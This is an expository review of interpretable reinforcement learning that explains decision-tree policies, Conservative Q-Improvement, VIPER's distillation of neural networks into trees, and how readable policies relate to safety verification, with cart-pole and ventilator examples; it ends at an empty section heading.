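# Interpretable Policies for Cautious Improvement and Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning

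## Reinforcement learning, decision trees and the case for readable policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which is a rule that maps states to actions. The goal of learning is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to Go, video games, robots and medical treatment. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of diabetes care, where the state describes the patient's diet, exercise and weight, the action is a dose of insulin, and the reward is positive while blood sugar stays in a healthy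 range.

Most current policies are neural networks, so a doctor cannot read a dosing rule from them. Rudin and colleagues count interpretable reinforcement learning among the ten grand challenges of their field. One family of methods restricts the policy to a form people can follow, most often a small decision tree. Its advocates hold that such a policy is easier to make safe.

### Cart-pole and the basic vocabulary

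Cart-pole is the usual small example. A pole is hinged at its base to a cart on a straight track, and the agent must keep the pole from falling. It can only push the cart left or right with a fixed force. Barto, Sutton and Anderson described the problem in 1983, and many researchers now use *Cart Pole* from Gymnasium, a library of test environments. The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Each starts at a random value between −0.05 and 0.05. The agent earns a reward of 1 for every step. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees from upright, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed. An older version stops at 200 steps, so a perfect score is 200 in some papers and 500 in others. An agent that pushes at random earns about 20 to 25, according to *Emergent Models* (2026).

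Mathematically, the problem is a Markov decision process. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2019) writes this as five items, ⟨S, A, P, γ, R⟩. S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. P gives the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state, and R gives the reward. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The cart-pole state therefore includes velocities, because an agent could not tell from the angle alone whether the pole is falling or swinging back up.

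The return of an episode is its total reward. With discounting, a reward that arrives t steps from now shrinks by a factor of γ to the power t:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Without discounting, the return in cart-pole equals the number of steps in the episode. At γ = 0.99, a full 500-step episode has a return of about 99 and a 25-step episode about 22, so a twentyfold difference in length becomes a little over a fourfold difference in return.

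*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines a Q-value as the expected return from taking a certain action in a certain state and following the policy afterwards. If the pole leans right and is still falling, pushing the cart right has a high Q-value because it brings the cart back under the pole, while pushing it left has a low one because it speeds the fall. When the pole is upright and almost still, the two Q-values hardly differ, because the agent can correct either push a moment later.

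Q-learning estimates these values from experience and picks the action with the highest one. After each step it moves the old estimate part of the way toward the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr)$$

With a learning rate α of 0.1 and γ of 0.99, an estimate of 50 rises to 51.04 after a reward of 1 when the best next value is 60. Policy-gradient methods, the main alternative, adjust the policy's action probabilities directly, making an action more likely if it turned out better than expected.

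### A policy with three nodes

A decision tree is a set of nested if-then rules. Each decision node compares one state variable with a threshold and sends the state down one of two branches. Each leaf holds an action. The tree below, with one decision node (the root) and two leaves, is a complete policy for cart-pole.

```
        pole angular velocity > 0 ?
             /             \
           yes              no
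           /                 \
     push right           push left
```

This tree is an illustration, not a result from a paper. It tests the angular velocity first because reacting early to it is key to keeping the pole upright, according to Imperial College London's *Why CartPole?*, a teaching page where visitors balance the pole by hand.

For example, the sample starting state in Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* has, after rounding, position 0.012, velocity −0.010, angle 0.023 and angular velocity 0.015. The angular velocity is greater than 0, so the root's "yes" branch leads to the leaf that pushes the cart right. This moves the cart back under the pole, which was leaning and turning slightly to the right. On the next step, the tree repeats the test on the new state.

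Silva and colleagues define the general case by recursion. A decision node η with variable j and threshold φ computes μ(x), which is 1 if x_j > φ and 0 otherwise. The output of the tree from that node down is

$$T_\eta(x) = \mu(x)\,T_{\text{yes}}(x) + (1-\mu(x))\,T_{\text{no}}(x),$$

and at a leaf it is simply the leaf's action. Since μ is always 0 or 1, every state ends in exactly one leaf. A tree with L leaves therefore cuts the state space into L box-shaped regions, and inside each region the action never changes. Some papers count leaves and others count all nodes; a tree with two branches at every decision node and L leaves has 2L − 1 nodes, so 16 leaves make 31 nodes.

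A reader can learn a good deal about the three-node tree without running it. The tree doesn't use the cart's position, so no rule turns the cart back as it nears the end of the track. It doesn't use the pole's angle either. A questionnaire in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) asked people which action a cart-pole tree takes when the pole velocity is 0.1, the pole angle −0.2 and the cart position 0.3. The three-node tree pushes right in that state. In radians, −0.2 is a lean of about 11.5 degrees to the left, half a degree short of failure, and the pole is on its way back up. Pushing right slows its recovery, which is a reason to review the rule.

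A neural network maps the same four numbers to the same two actions. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) trains networks with two layers of 64 neurons for comparison. With four inputs and two outputs, each network has 4,610 parameters, or adjustable numbers, and nearly all of them contribute to every push. The tree has one variable, one threshold and two actions. Even so, the network is tiny by the standards of the field, where Silva and colleagues speak of millions of parameters. A reader could use the 4,610 numbers to calculate the network's output for a single state, but couldn't see from them what the policy does near the edge of the track.

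### Readable policies and explanations of unreadable ones

Someone who needs to understand such a network can try to explain it or replace it. Saulières, whose survey covers more than 250 papers, uses the standard terms for this distinction. A post-hoc explanation is produced after training and leaves the opaque policy in place, while an intrinsic explanation comes from a policy that people can read directly. A decision tree can serve either purpose. It is an explanation if it only imitates the network that controls the cart, and it is then correct where the two agree. If the tree controls the cart, it is the policy. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, a method that copies a trained network into a tree and then lets the tree act. Saulières classifies VIPER as a surrogate model method because of how it trains, but for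 safety, what matters is whether the network or the tree chooses the actions.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known case for replacing black-box models with interpretable ones. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that an explanation that matched the original model everywhere would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. Any separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent of cases, and the user does not know which cases those are.

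Even a model that matches another model's outputs may not explain them, because the two can reach the same outputs in different ways. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS scores, found that the linear model used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history.

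Rudin also calls it a myth that models must give up accuracy to be interpretable. When the data consist of meaningful variables, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. For example, a three-rule list that uses only age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses 130-odd inputs. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Reading the models and correcting the data produced larger gains.

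Critics have disputed both halves of the argument. *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of transparent methods in medicine, presents a strong form of the accuracy objection, in which a readable model with five variables catches 75 per cent of imminent cardiac arrests and an opaque one with hundreds of variables catches 85 per cent. Refusing the opaque model could lead to more deaths. The paper first replies that such gaps often reflect too little investment in the readable alternative. That may well be true in general, but it is little help to a hospital that has made the investment and still sees the gap.

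*No silver bullet* raises a different objection, that readable models still need explaining. Suppose a larger cart-pole tree first tests whether the pole leans right, then on both branches tests whether the angular velocity exceeds 1 and pushes right if so. Someone reading a path that ends in this push will give two reasons for it, although the angular velocity alone determines it. Such redundancy can grow without limit as variables are added, but programs can remove it from tree explanations very efficiently. The objection concerns how much people can learn by reading a tree unaided. It doesn't refute Rudin's first point, because the path, redundant or not, is what the policy computes.

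Most of Rudin's evidence comes from classification, where one prediction doesn't affect the next. Rudin and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to be harder because actions change which states come next and rewards may arrive late. A decision tree for balancing a pole shows which push follows from each state, but whether the pole is still up a hundred steps later also depends on physics that the tree doesn't include. Rudin and colleagues leave open under what conditions a readable policy can match an opaque one. They also claim less for readability than many of its promoters do, saying only that it lets people decide whether or not to trust a model.

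### Three meanings of "conservative" and two of "safe"

The word "conservative" is confusing in this literature because it has three uses. In *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019), it describes a method that is slow to enlarge the tree, adding a branch only when the expected gain in return passes a threshold.

Cautious improvement can also mean staying close to a trusted policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training method, does something similar, using the policy before each update as the reference. According to Vos and Verwer, PPO gives no extra credit for changing an action's probability by more than a set ratio, typically 20 per cent. If the old policy pushed right with probability 0.5 in some state and pushing right worked well, raising that probability above 0.6 earns no further credit in that update.

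The third use is to guarantee that a new policy performs no worse than the baseline policy already in service. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, test for this empirically when they simplify trees. They rerun the policy after each edit and keep the edit only if the measured return does not drop by more than a set tolerance. Safe policy improvement is stricter and provides a guarantee, usually one that holds with a stated probability.

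None of the three implies the others. Changing a single leaf of the cart-pole tree from "push right" to "push left" adds no nodes, but it reverses the action in half the state space, so the policy always pushes left. Closeness to the previous policy also doesn't determine performance, since a policy can do worse after a small change or better after a change to its actions almost everywhere.

"Safe" has two meanings, and confusing them is the more serious mistake. In one, a safe policy is a policy with a high expected return. In the other, it never enters a forbidden state. For cart-pole, *In Search of Trees* (2024) writes the second kind as a specification: the position must stay between −2.4 and 2.4, and the angle within 12 degrees of upright. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, give the general form for a horizon of n steps:

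$$\forall s_0 \in S_0 \;\; \forall t \le n : \; s_t \in S_{\text{safe}}$$

A policy is safe for n steps if, from every possible start, the system is in the safe set at every step up to n. König and colleagues found that high return and this kind of safety do not coincide even in cart-pole, where the reward counts exactly the steps before a failure. Their verifier could not prove any of the tested trees with near-maximal return safe for 200 steps, and for one tree the proof stopped at 27 steps.

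The gap arises because return is averaged over starting states, while the safety property must hold for every one. A policy that lasts 500 steps from 999 of 1,000 starting states and falls at step 27 from the other has an average return of 499.5. Some of the gap may also come from the verifier, which overestimates the set of states the system can reach, so a "safe" verdict is a proof but an "unsafe" verdict can be a false alarm.

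### The safety argument in four steps

The argument that readable policies are safer is spread over several papers, and it has four steps.

1. The object that people inspect is the object that acts. Roth and colleagues set their tree apart from after-the-fact explanations on this ground: it is "simultaneously the policy used to perform the task". Rudin's point about faithfulness is the same claim for models of every kind.

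2. A tree small enough to read can act well enough. Bastani and colleagues obtained a perfect score of 200 with a three-node tree, on a version of cart-pole in which the cart also has to travel right. They argue, following earlier work on compressing models, that neural networks do better mainly because they are easier to train, so that a trained network can guide a tree to similar performance. Vos and Verwer, who limit their trees to 16 leaves and train them without a teacher, report a mean return of 493.75 on the 500-step version, against 492.62 for a network. Size matters to this step. Ringer and Tokic ask that a policy be compact enough for a person to read and simulate, and Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, hold that a transparent form is not sufficient by itself. Roth and colleagues recall an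 early chess program that "explained" itself with a decision tree so complex that chess experts had difficulty following it. For Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, a size-limited tree qualifies because a person can trace any decision by hand and can understand each node as a rule.

3. A reader or a verifier can then find dangerous behaviour. According to Roth and colleagues, a tree of reasonable size with labelled variables lets a person understand the policy without watching it run. Bastani and colleagues rely on a program instead. Their verifier found that a 31-node tree for a toy version of the game Pong could miss the ball near the edge of the screen; they examined the case by hand, added one node with a safer action, and proved that the repaired policy never loses. The two kinds of inspector need different things. A person needs few nodes and meaningful variables.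 A verifier of this kind needs a model of how the environment moves, but it can cope with trees that no one would care to read.

4. Later changes can stay within checked limits. Roth and colleagues imagine a household robot whose owner goes on a diet and edits the one rule that concerns it, with no retraining. The check differs from paper to paper. Ringer and Tokic accept an edit on the strength of measured return, whereas König and colleagues, on cart-pole, let a retrained tree replace the current one only if the verifier can prove it safe for at least as many steps. An edit can pass either test and fail the other.

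## Growing a tree only when the policy improves

The safety argument depends on a tree that is small enough to read and still chooses good actions. Conservative Q-Improvement (CQI), Roth and colleagues' method, starts with the smallest possible tree and enlarges it only when a new test is expected to raise the return. It does not use a neural network as a teacher.

### From one leaf to a tree

The tree starts as a single leaf that holds one Q-value for each action. When the agent isn't exploring, it takes the action with the highest value, whatever the state. In cart-pole, the leaf would hold two values, and the agent would favour pushing the cart in the same direction in every state. After each step, the usual Q-learning rule updates the value of the action just taken.

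Each leaf also keeps a list of candidate splits, which are tests that could replace the leaf, such as "pole angular velocity > 0". For each side of a test, CQI estimates a Q-value for every action and the share of the leaf's visits that fall on that side. The user sets how many thresholds to try for each state variable. With three, a cart-pole leaf has 12 candidates and 48 extra Q-values, since each candidate has two sides and there are two actions. These estimates don't affect the agent's behaviour until CQI makes the split.

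Better actions in a region that the agent rarely visits add little to the return, so CQI also tracks how often the agent reaches each leaf. Every node stores the share of visits that it receives from the node above, as a running average over roughly the last thousand. Multiplying these shares along the path from the root gives the leaf's share of all steps. If 40 per cent of steps take the root's left branch and half of those reach a certain leaf, that leaf accounts for 20 per cent. The estimated gain from a split is

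$$\Delta = V\,\bigl[f_{\text{left}}\,(Q_{\text{left}} - Q_{\text{leaf}}) + f_{\text{right}}\,(Q_{\text{right}} - Q_{\text{leaf}})\bigr],$$

where V is the leaf's share of all steps, the two f's are the shares of the leaf's visits that go to each side, and each side's Q is the value of its best action.

Suppose the agent spends 20 per cent of its steps in a leaf whose best action is worth 10. A candidate split would send 70 per cent of those steps to a child worth 11 and 30 per cent to a child worth 14. Both children can be worth more than the leaf because each uses its own best action, while the leaf must use one action for all its states. The gain from the split is 0.2 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4) = 0.38.

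CQI makes the split only if this gain exceeds a threshold. At every step without a split, it multiplies the threshold by a number just below 1. If the threshold starts at 10 and the multiplier is 0.9999, the number of steps before a gain of 0.38 is enough is

$$n = \frac{\ln(10/0.38)}{-\ln(0.9999)} \approx 32{,}700.$$

The whole tree shares one threshold, so a split with a large gain tends to pass before one with a small gain. After a split the threshold returns to 10. Roth and colleagues give a reason for the reset: the Q-values are less accurate just after the tree has changed, so another split should need stronger justification. (The reset appears in their prose but not in their pseudocode, which matters to anyone implementing the method.)

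The threshold has no lower limit, so any positive estimated gain eventually passes unless another split resets the threshold first. A gain one-tenth the size passes only about 23,000 steps later. The threshold therefore controls how quickly the tree grows without requiring a minimum improvement.

### Earlier trees split to predict better

Growing a tree during reinforcement learning was an old idea by 2019, but most methods grew it to predict returns more accurately. In the 1990s, McCallum's *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning* described U-Tree, which splits a leaf when a statistical test finds that expected rewards on the two sides follow different distributions. McCallum tested it on a simulated highway, where the agent chose where to look and when to change lanes among faster and slower trucks. U-Tree reduced the task's more than 21,000 world states to 143 and did better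 than a policy that an expert had written by hand in two hours. *Tree Based Discretization for Continuous State Space Reinforcement Learning* (Uther and Veloso, 1998) extended the method to continuous variables such as distances and speeds. Larry Pyeatt's 2003 method, with which Roth and colleagues compared their own, records how the Q-values in a leaf change and splits the leaf when the changes look like a mixture of two distributions.

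A tree that predicts value can make splits that a readable policy doesn't need, because two states can differ in value and still call for the same action. *Policy Tree* (Das Gupta, Talvitie and Bowling, 2015) gives the example of a tiny grid world where the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. At a discount factor of 0.5, the values of the five cells are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.13 and 0.07, halving with each step away from the goal. A tree must eventually separate all five cells to predict their values, but it can choose between going up and going right by testing only whether there is a wall above.

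Das Gupta and colleagues had already built a tree that grows only when the expected return improves, which is CQI's central idea. Each leaf of their tree holds a weighted formula over all the input features instead of a single action, which makes the tree hard to read. But their procedure for choosing a split is more careful than CQI's. It alternates between improving the leaves and growing the tree, and it holds the policy fixed over many episodes while evaluating possible splits, "to avoid splitting on noise". They also tested random splits to check that the benefit came from well-chosen splits and not just from having more parameters, a control that Roth and colleagues did not run.

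### The RobotNav test

Roth and colleagues tested CQI on RobotNav, a two-dimensional simulation in which a robot must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They added an optional set of four actions defined relative to the goal: move straight towards it, straight away from it, or sideways to the left or right. They trained each method for 500,000 steps, then ran its final policy for another 50,000 to measure average reward per episode. They tuned CQI twice, once for high reward and once for a small tree, and ran ten trials of each setting.

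| Method | Nodes, mean (std. dev.) | Reward per episode, mean (std. dev.) |
|---|---|---|
| Pyeatt method | 194.2 (2.35) | −75.73 (59.05) |
| CQI, tuned for reward | 20.2 (1.40) | −18.59 (0.45) |
| CQI, tuned for size | 7 (0) | −27.20 (26.50) |

One failed trial lowered the size-tuned average. The other nine averaged −18.825, almost as good as the reward-tuned version, so the failed one scored about −102.6. Three tests and four leaves were therefore enough for the task in nine of the ten trials. The Pyeatt method's results varied widely, from −182.57 to −19.58 across trials.

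The sizes in the table depend heavily on how often the settings allowed a split. The best Pyeatt setting required a leaf to record 5,000 changes before splitting. If each step adds one entry and new leaves start with an empty record, 500,000 steps allow at most 100 splits, or 201 nodes. The trees averaged 194.2 nodes, so the method was splitting nearly as often as it could. Similarly, the size-tuned CQI's threshold started at 10 million and took about 161,000 steps to fall to 1, so the training run was just long enough for three splits with gains of around 1. A fourth would have fit only if the gains averaged about 37. All ten trees had exactly three splits. When Roth and colleagues raised the starting threshold above 100 million, the reward fell below −100 because the tree no longer had time to make enough splits.

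Roth and colleagues made a better comparison in a further experiment, where they kept the Pyeatt method's trees small by requiring 50,000 recorded changes before a split. These trees had 19 or 21 nodes, about the size of the reward-tuned CQI trees, and grew at about the same pace of one split every 50,000 steps. Their average reward was about −102.6, against −18.59 for CQI. Because size and pace were nearly equal, most of that difference probably comes from where the two methods put their splits. Some of it may come from tuning, since Roth and colleagues report no new search over the Pyeatt method's learning rate for the smaller trees. Their original search was also uneven, as the ranges they list amount to 960 combinations of settings for CQI and 50 for the Pyeatt method.

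The paper gives results only for the RobotNav environment. It mentions preliminary experiments in other environments that showed "the same behavior", but gives no figures for them. It assumes that people find smaller trees easier to interpret, and nobody was asked to read the trees grown in the experiments.

### What is conservative about it

CQI adds nodes conservatively, but it puts no confidence bound on a split's gain, which is a difference between estimates. A gain of 0.38 based on a few lucky visits therefore counts as much as one based on thousands. Choosing the best of many candidates makes this worse, because the top candidate is often the one whose value CQI has overestimated the most. The slow threshold helps indirectly by giving the estimates time to settle.

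Another weakness of the printed formula is that it uses the Q-value of the action the agent has just taken as the leaf's present value, and during exploration that action may be random. Suppose the leaf in the earlier example has a second action worth 6, and a candidate split leaves the action worth 10 as the best on both sides. The true gain is zero, so the split should never be made. But if the agent has just tried the action worth 6, the formula gives a gain of 0.2 × (10 − 6) = 0.8, and the threshold falls below 0.8 after about 25,300 steps. At that stage of the RobotNav schedule, about three-quarters of the agent's actions are random. CQI subtracts the same number from every candidate in a leaf, so the flaw doesn't change which one ranks first, but it lets CQI split too early or when no split is worth making.

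The pseudocode for the candidates may contain a misprint. After each visit, it computes a candidate's new Q-value by mixing the latest result with the leaf's estimate rather than with the candidate's own earlier estimate. As written, this discards what the candidate learned from previous visits, but the paper's text describes candidates that maintain their own values.

These errors matter more because CQI's trees only grow, so it can't correct them. Vos and Verwer object that such greedy methods "can never update the tree structure again" after creating a branch, which makes it hard to recover from mistakes. The leaves keep learning, so a leaf that pushes left can later switch to pushing right, but the tests above it are permanent. If a cart-pole tree first split on the cart's position when it should have split on angular velocity, it would have to test angular velocity separately on both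 sides, which would add four nodes and make the policy more confusing. Vos and Verwer, whose own method refits the whole tree in every round, didn't include CQI in their experiments, so it is unknown how much the restriction reduces reward. Roth and colleagues suggest trees that rebalance as future work. *Multi-Modal Utile Distinctions* (Dabney and McGovern, 2010) had already added restructuring during learning to a tree of the U-Tree family, to keep it compact.

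This caution doesn't extend to how the agent acts while it learns. In the RobotNav runs, every action was random at first, and the random share fell steadily to 5 per cent over the first 100,000 steps and then stayed there, giving about 72,500 random choices in a training run. The non-random choices are hardly safer early on, because a tree with one leaf can't react to an obstacle. In the size-tuned version, where the threshold starts at 10 million, the one-leaf stage lasts well over 100,000 steps at any plausible gain. This is acceptable for a simulated robot. CQI also doesn't check that the policy performs at least as well after a split as it did before, which methods with a guarantee of safe policy improvement are designed to ensure.

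### Later uses

There is little evidence from outside the original paper. PyPI hosts *A C++ implementation of Conservative Q-Improvement*, whose project description is only "TODO". Two research groups have applied the method to new problems, but neither repeated the RobotNav comparison.

In *Let people fail!*, Matarese, Rea and colleagues (2024) used CQI to train a tree that advised people running a simulated nuclear power plant with eight state variables and twelve actions. Participants could ask a computer or a humanoid robot what it would do next and why. To explain its advice, the system picked one test from the path through the tree, for example that the water level in the steam generator was at or below 25. Matarese and colleagues report that the tree achieved "optimal performance" but give no figure or comparison. In the final test of understanding, the 11 participants who had worked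 without help did better than three of the four assisted groups, although they had damaged the simulated plant more often during practice.

The medical application is more informative about safety. Lee, Mahendra and Aswani (2024), in *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation*, trained CQI trees to choose ventilator settings from the records of 10,739 intensive care episodes. No patient is exposed to a random action during this training, but the same would be true of any algorithm that learns from records. Lee and colleagues also added a hard limit on the depth of the tree, which the original CQI lacks. They compared CQI with a policy that imitates clinicians and with Conservative Q-Learning, a neural method. Unlike in CQI, "conservative" in that name means pessimistic about actions that are rare in the data.

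High oxygen concentrations and large breaths can injure the lungs, so Lee and colleagues trained some trees with a reward that penalized these settings and others without the penalty. A tree of depth 5 trained without the penalty chose a high oxygen concentration in 99.25 per cent of time steps, while trees of the same depth trained with it never did. The difference came from the reward, since both kinds of tree were trained with the same algorithm and size limit.

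Never choosing an aggressive setting also has a drawback, because some patients need one. Lee and colleagues estimated outcomes with a model that predicts a patient's next state from similar recorded cases. Blood oxygen ended at 95 per cent or higher in 99.0 per cent of simulated episodes under the penalised depth-3 tree and 99.7 per cent under the penalised depth-5 tree, compared with 98.1 per cent under the policy that imitates clinicians. In the episodes that ended lower, blood oxygen fell by an average of 1.19 points under the depth-3 tree, 1.87 under the depth-5 tree and 0.47 under the imitation policy, but rose by 0.63 under the penalised neural policy. Each average covers a different and very small set of patients. If the averages come from the 20 per cent of the data held out for testing, the depth-5 figure covers about six simulated patients and the neural policy's about three.

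Lee and colleagues could also read the learned policy. In one part of a depth-4 tree, most decisions depended on carbon dioxide in the blood, with cut-offs at 19.5 and 92.1 mmHg, far from the ranges clinicians typically aim for. Other tests in the tree, on lung function and airway pressure, were closer to clinical practice.

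## Copying a trained neural network into a tree

Conservative Q-Improvement learns its tree from the agent's own experience. A more common approach trains a neural network first and then fits a tree to the network's behaviour. Among the works up to 2024 that Saulières lists, 17 build a decision tree this way and 10 learn one directly. Training the network is the hard part, because it involves learning from rewards that may arrive late. Fitting the tree is then an ordinary classification problem of predicting which action the network would take in a given state.

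### Why the teacher's own paths are not enough

Imitation learning means learning from a teacher's examples. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, records the states the teacher visits and the actions it takes there, and fits a classifier to them. A good cart-pole teacher keeps the pole nearly upright, so the recording contains few states in which the pole leans 8 degrees. A student that makes a small mistake can end up in such a state with no example to follow, and its next mistake takes it further from the states the teacher visited.

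*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how a student's errors can compound. Suppose the student errs with probability ε in the states that the teacher visits, and an episode lasts T steps. In the worst case, one error causes errors at all the remaining steps, so the expected number of errors can grow as T²ε. With 200 steps and an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the expected number is up to 40, compared with 0.2 if the student stayed on the teacher's path.

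More recordings of the same kind don't help. Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to steer a kart in a racing game whose track floats in space. The kart kept falling off with behaviour cloning, no matter how many laps the human expert drove, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to recover.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), also trains the student on states that the student itself reaches. In the first round the teacher acts, and the student learns from the recording. In each later round the student acts, every state it reaches is labelled with the action the teacher would have taken, and a new student learns from all the data so far. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each, the kart no longer fell off the track. In a Super Mario game, behaviour cloning often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the teacher always jumped from a distance.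 With DAgger, the teacher also labelled the states where Mario was stuck, so the student could learn to get past the obstacle.

DAgger has two requirements that matter for safety. The student must make mistakes during training, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a real robot. The teacher must also choose good actions in states it would never have reached itself, where a neural network may have had little training.

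### How VIPER builds a tree

VIPER, Bastani and colleagues' method, applies DAgger to decision trees and adds a weight for each state. It works as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset and use the teacher as the first policy.
2. Run the current policy for M episodes. For every state it reaches, record the teacher's action.
3. Add these pairs to the pairs from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from the whole collection, picking each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
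5. Fit a tree to the training set with CART, a standard algorithm from 1984 that repeatedly splits the data with the test that best separates the actions.
6. Make this tree the current policy and return to step 2. After N rounds, keep the tree that does best in validation.

The weight is the gap between the teacher's value for the state and the Q-value of the worst action:

$$w(s) = V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a)$$

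Here V*(s) is the return the teacher expects from state s, which equals its highest Q-value if it always picks the best action. If the pole is falling to the right and the teacher's Q-values are 90 for pushing right and 10 for pushing left, the weight is 80. If the pole is upright and the Q-values are 90 and 88, the weight is 2. The first state will appear 40 times as often in CART's training data, so CART will use its splits to predict the correct action there.

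Teachers trained with policy gradients may have no Q-values, so Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability instead. A teacher that pushes right with probability 0.99 gives the state a weight of about 4.6, and one that pushes right with probability 0.6 gives it about 0.4. This weight measures how strongly the teacher prefers an action, which may differ from how much the reward depends on that action.

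### Why agreement is the wrong target

The weights come from a result about how much mistakes reduce the return. Suppose the student takes action a_t in state s_t at step t. Its loss at that step is V_t(s_t) − Q_t(s_t, a_t), the drop in the teacher's expected return if the teacher took over immediately afterwards. In cart-pole, a push that the teacher could easily correct has a loss near zero. If the teacher could have lasted all 150 remaining steps before a push but only 20 after it, the loss is 130.

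Without discounting, the Q-value is the reward r_t plus the expected value of the next state. The expected total loss over an episode is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl[V_t(s_t) - r_t - V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\bigr] = V_0(s_0) - \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t.$$

Every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, and the last value is zero because the episode is over. What remains is the teacher's return minus the student's. The losses add up to exactly the return that the student gives up. (The proof in the paper's appendix prints 1/T where the lemma has T, but the lemma is correct.)

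Counting disagreements can give the opposite ranking, as Bastani and colleagues show with a row of cells. In a version with 19 cells, numbered −9 to 9, the agent starts at cell 0 and has 30 steps. Reaching cell 9 gives a reward of 29.5. Stepping down from cell −8 leads to a goal with a reward of 30, while cell −9 is a dead end with no reward. The teacher walks left to cell −8 and steps down. A student that always goes left agrees with the teacher in nine of the ten cells it visits, but it gets no reward because it doesn't step down at cell −8. A student that always goes right agrees in only one of its ten cells and gets 29.5.

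VIPER's weights would not fix this case. In the example, an unavailable action ends the episode, so stepping down anywhere except at cell −8 loses all 30. The gap between the best and worst action is therefore 30 in every cell from −8 to 8, and the student that goes left still scores higher on weighted agreement. The exact loss depends on the action the student took, but the weight is calculated as if it took the worst one. With two actions, as in cart-pole, the loss and the weight are equal whenever the student disagrees with a teacher that picks the best action.

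Bastani and colleagues also prove a bound for Q-DAgger, the general method behind VIPER. The student's return falls short of the teacher's by at most Tε plus a term that barely grows with T, where ε is now the weighted training error. The bound for DAgger is uTε, where ε is the unweighted error and u is the most return a single wrong action can lose. One bad push in cart-pole can lose all future reward, so u can be as large as T, and the bound becomes quadratic in T again even if the student makes mistakes only where they are harmless.

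The evidence for VIPER is experimental, because the theorem does not apply to decision trees. It assumes a convex loss, which decision trees do not have, and requires a number of rounds that grows with T². For a 200-step task, T² is 40,000, whereas Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds on Pong.

### The trees of 2018

| Task | Network's return | Tree's return | Nodes in tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, moving right | 200 | 200 | 3 |
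| Toy Pong | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Atari Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

In Atari Pong, 21 is a perfect score. The teacher played from images, but the tree received a short list of symbolic variables, such as the ball's position and the paddle's velocity. (The paper calls this state seven-dimensional but lists eight variables.) A separate program had to extract these variables from the screen, and nobody can check that program by reading the tree.

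The weights made the trees much smaller. DAgger without the weights needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score of 21 in Pong, about ten times as many as VIPER. For a score of 20, DAgger needed 3,459 nodes and VIPER needed 127. VIPER needed six times as many nodes to score 21 as to score 20.

The tree for half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, kept 96 per cent of the network's return, but it is hard to read. It has 4,879 leaves and would fill about 195 pages if printed with one node per line and 50 lines per page. If each leaf stores a value for each of the six motors, the tree contains about 39,000 numbers. A network with two layers of 64 neurons, the size that Vos and Verwer used for comparison, would need 5,702 numbers for the standard version of the task.

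A person could still follow a single decision, which would take at most 13 tests if the tree were perfectly balanced. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) measures the readability of a single decision by the time a policy takes to compute an action, and the readability of the whole policy by its size in bytes. Trees come out as more interpretable than neural networks on the first measure, but a small network can beat a tree on the second. The safety argument depends on being able to read the whole policy, because someone looking for a dangerous rule does not know in advance which path it is on.

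Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, copied the policies of simulated drones into trees with about 1,800 decision nodes each. For auditing, they suggest extracting subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes by tracing the paths to leaves where collisions are likely. Reading only these subtrees is a compromise, because it helps with known dangers but cannot reveal one that nobody thought to trace.

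Size matters less to a verifier than to a reader, but Bastani and colleagues report no proof about the half-cheetah tree.

### Programs instead of trees

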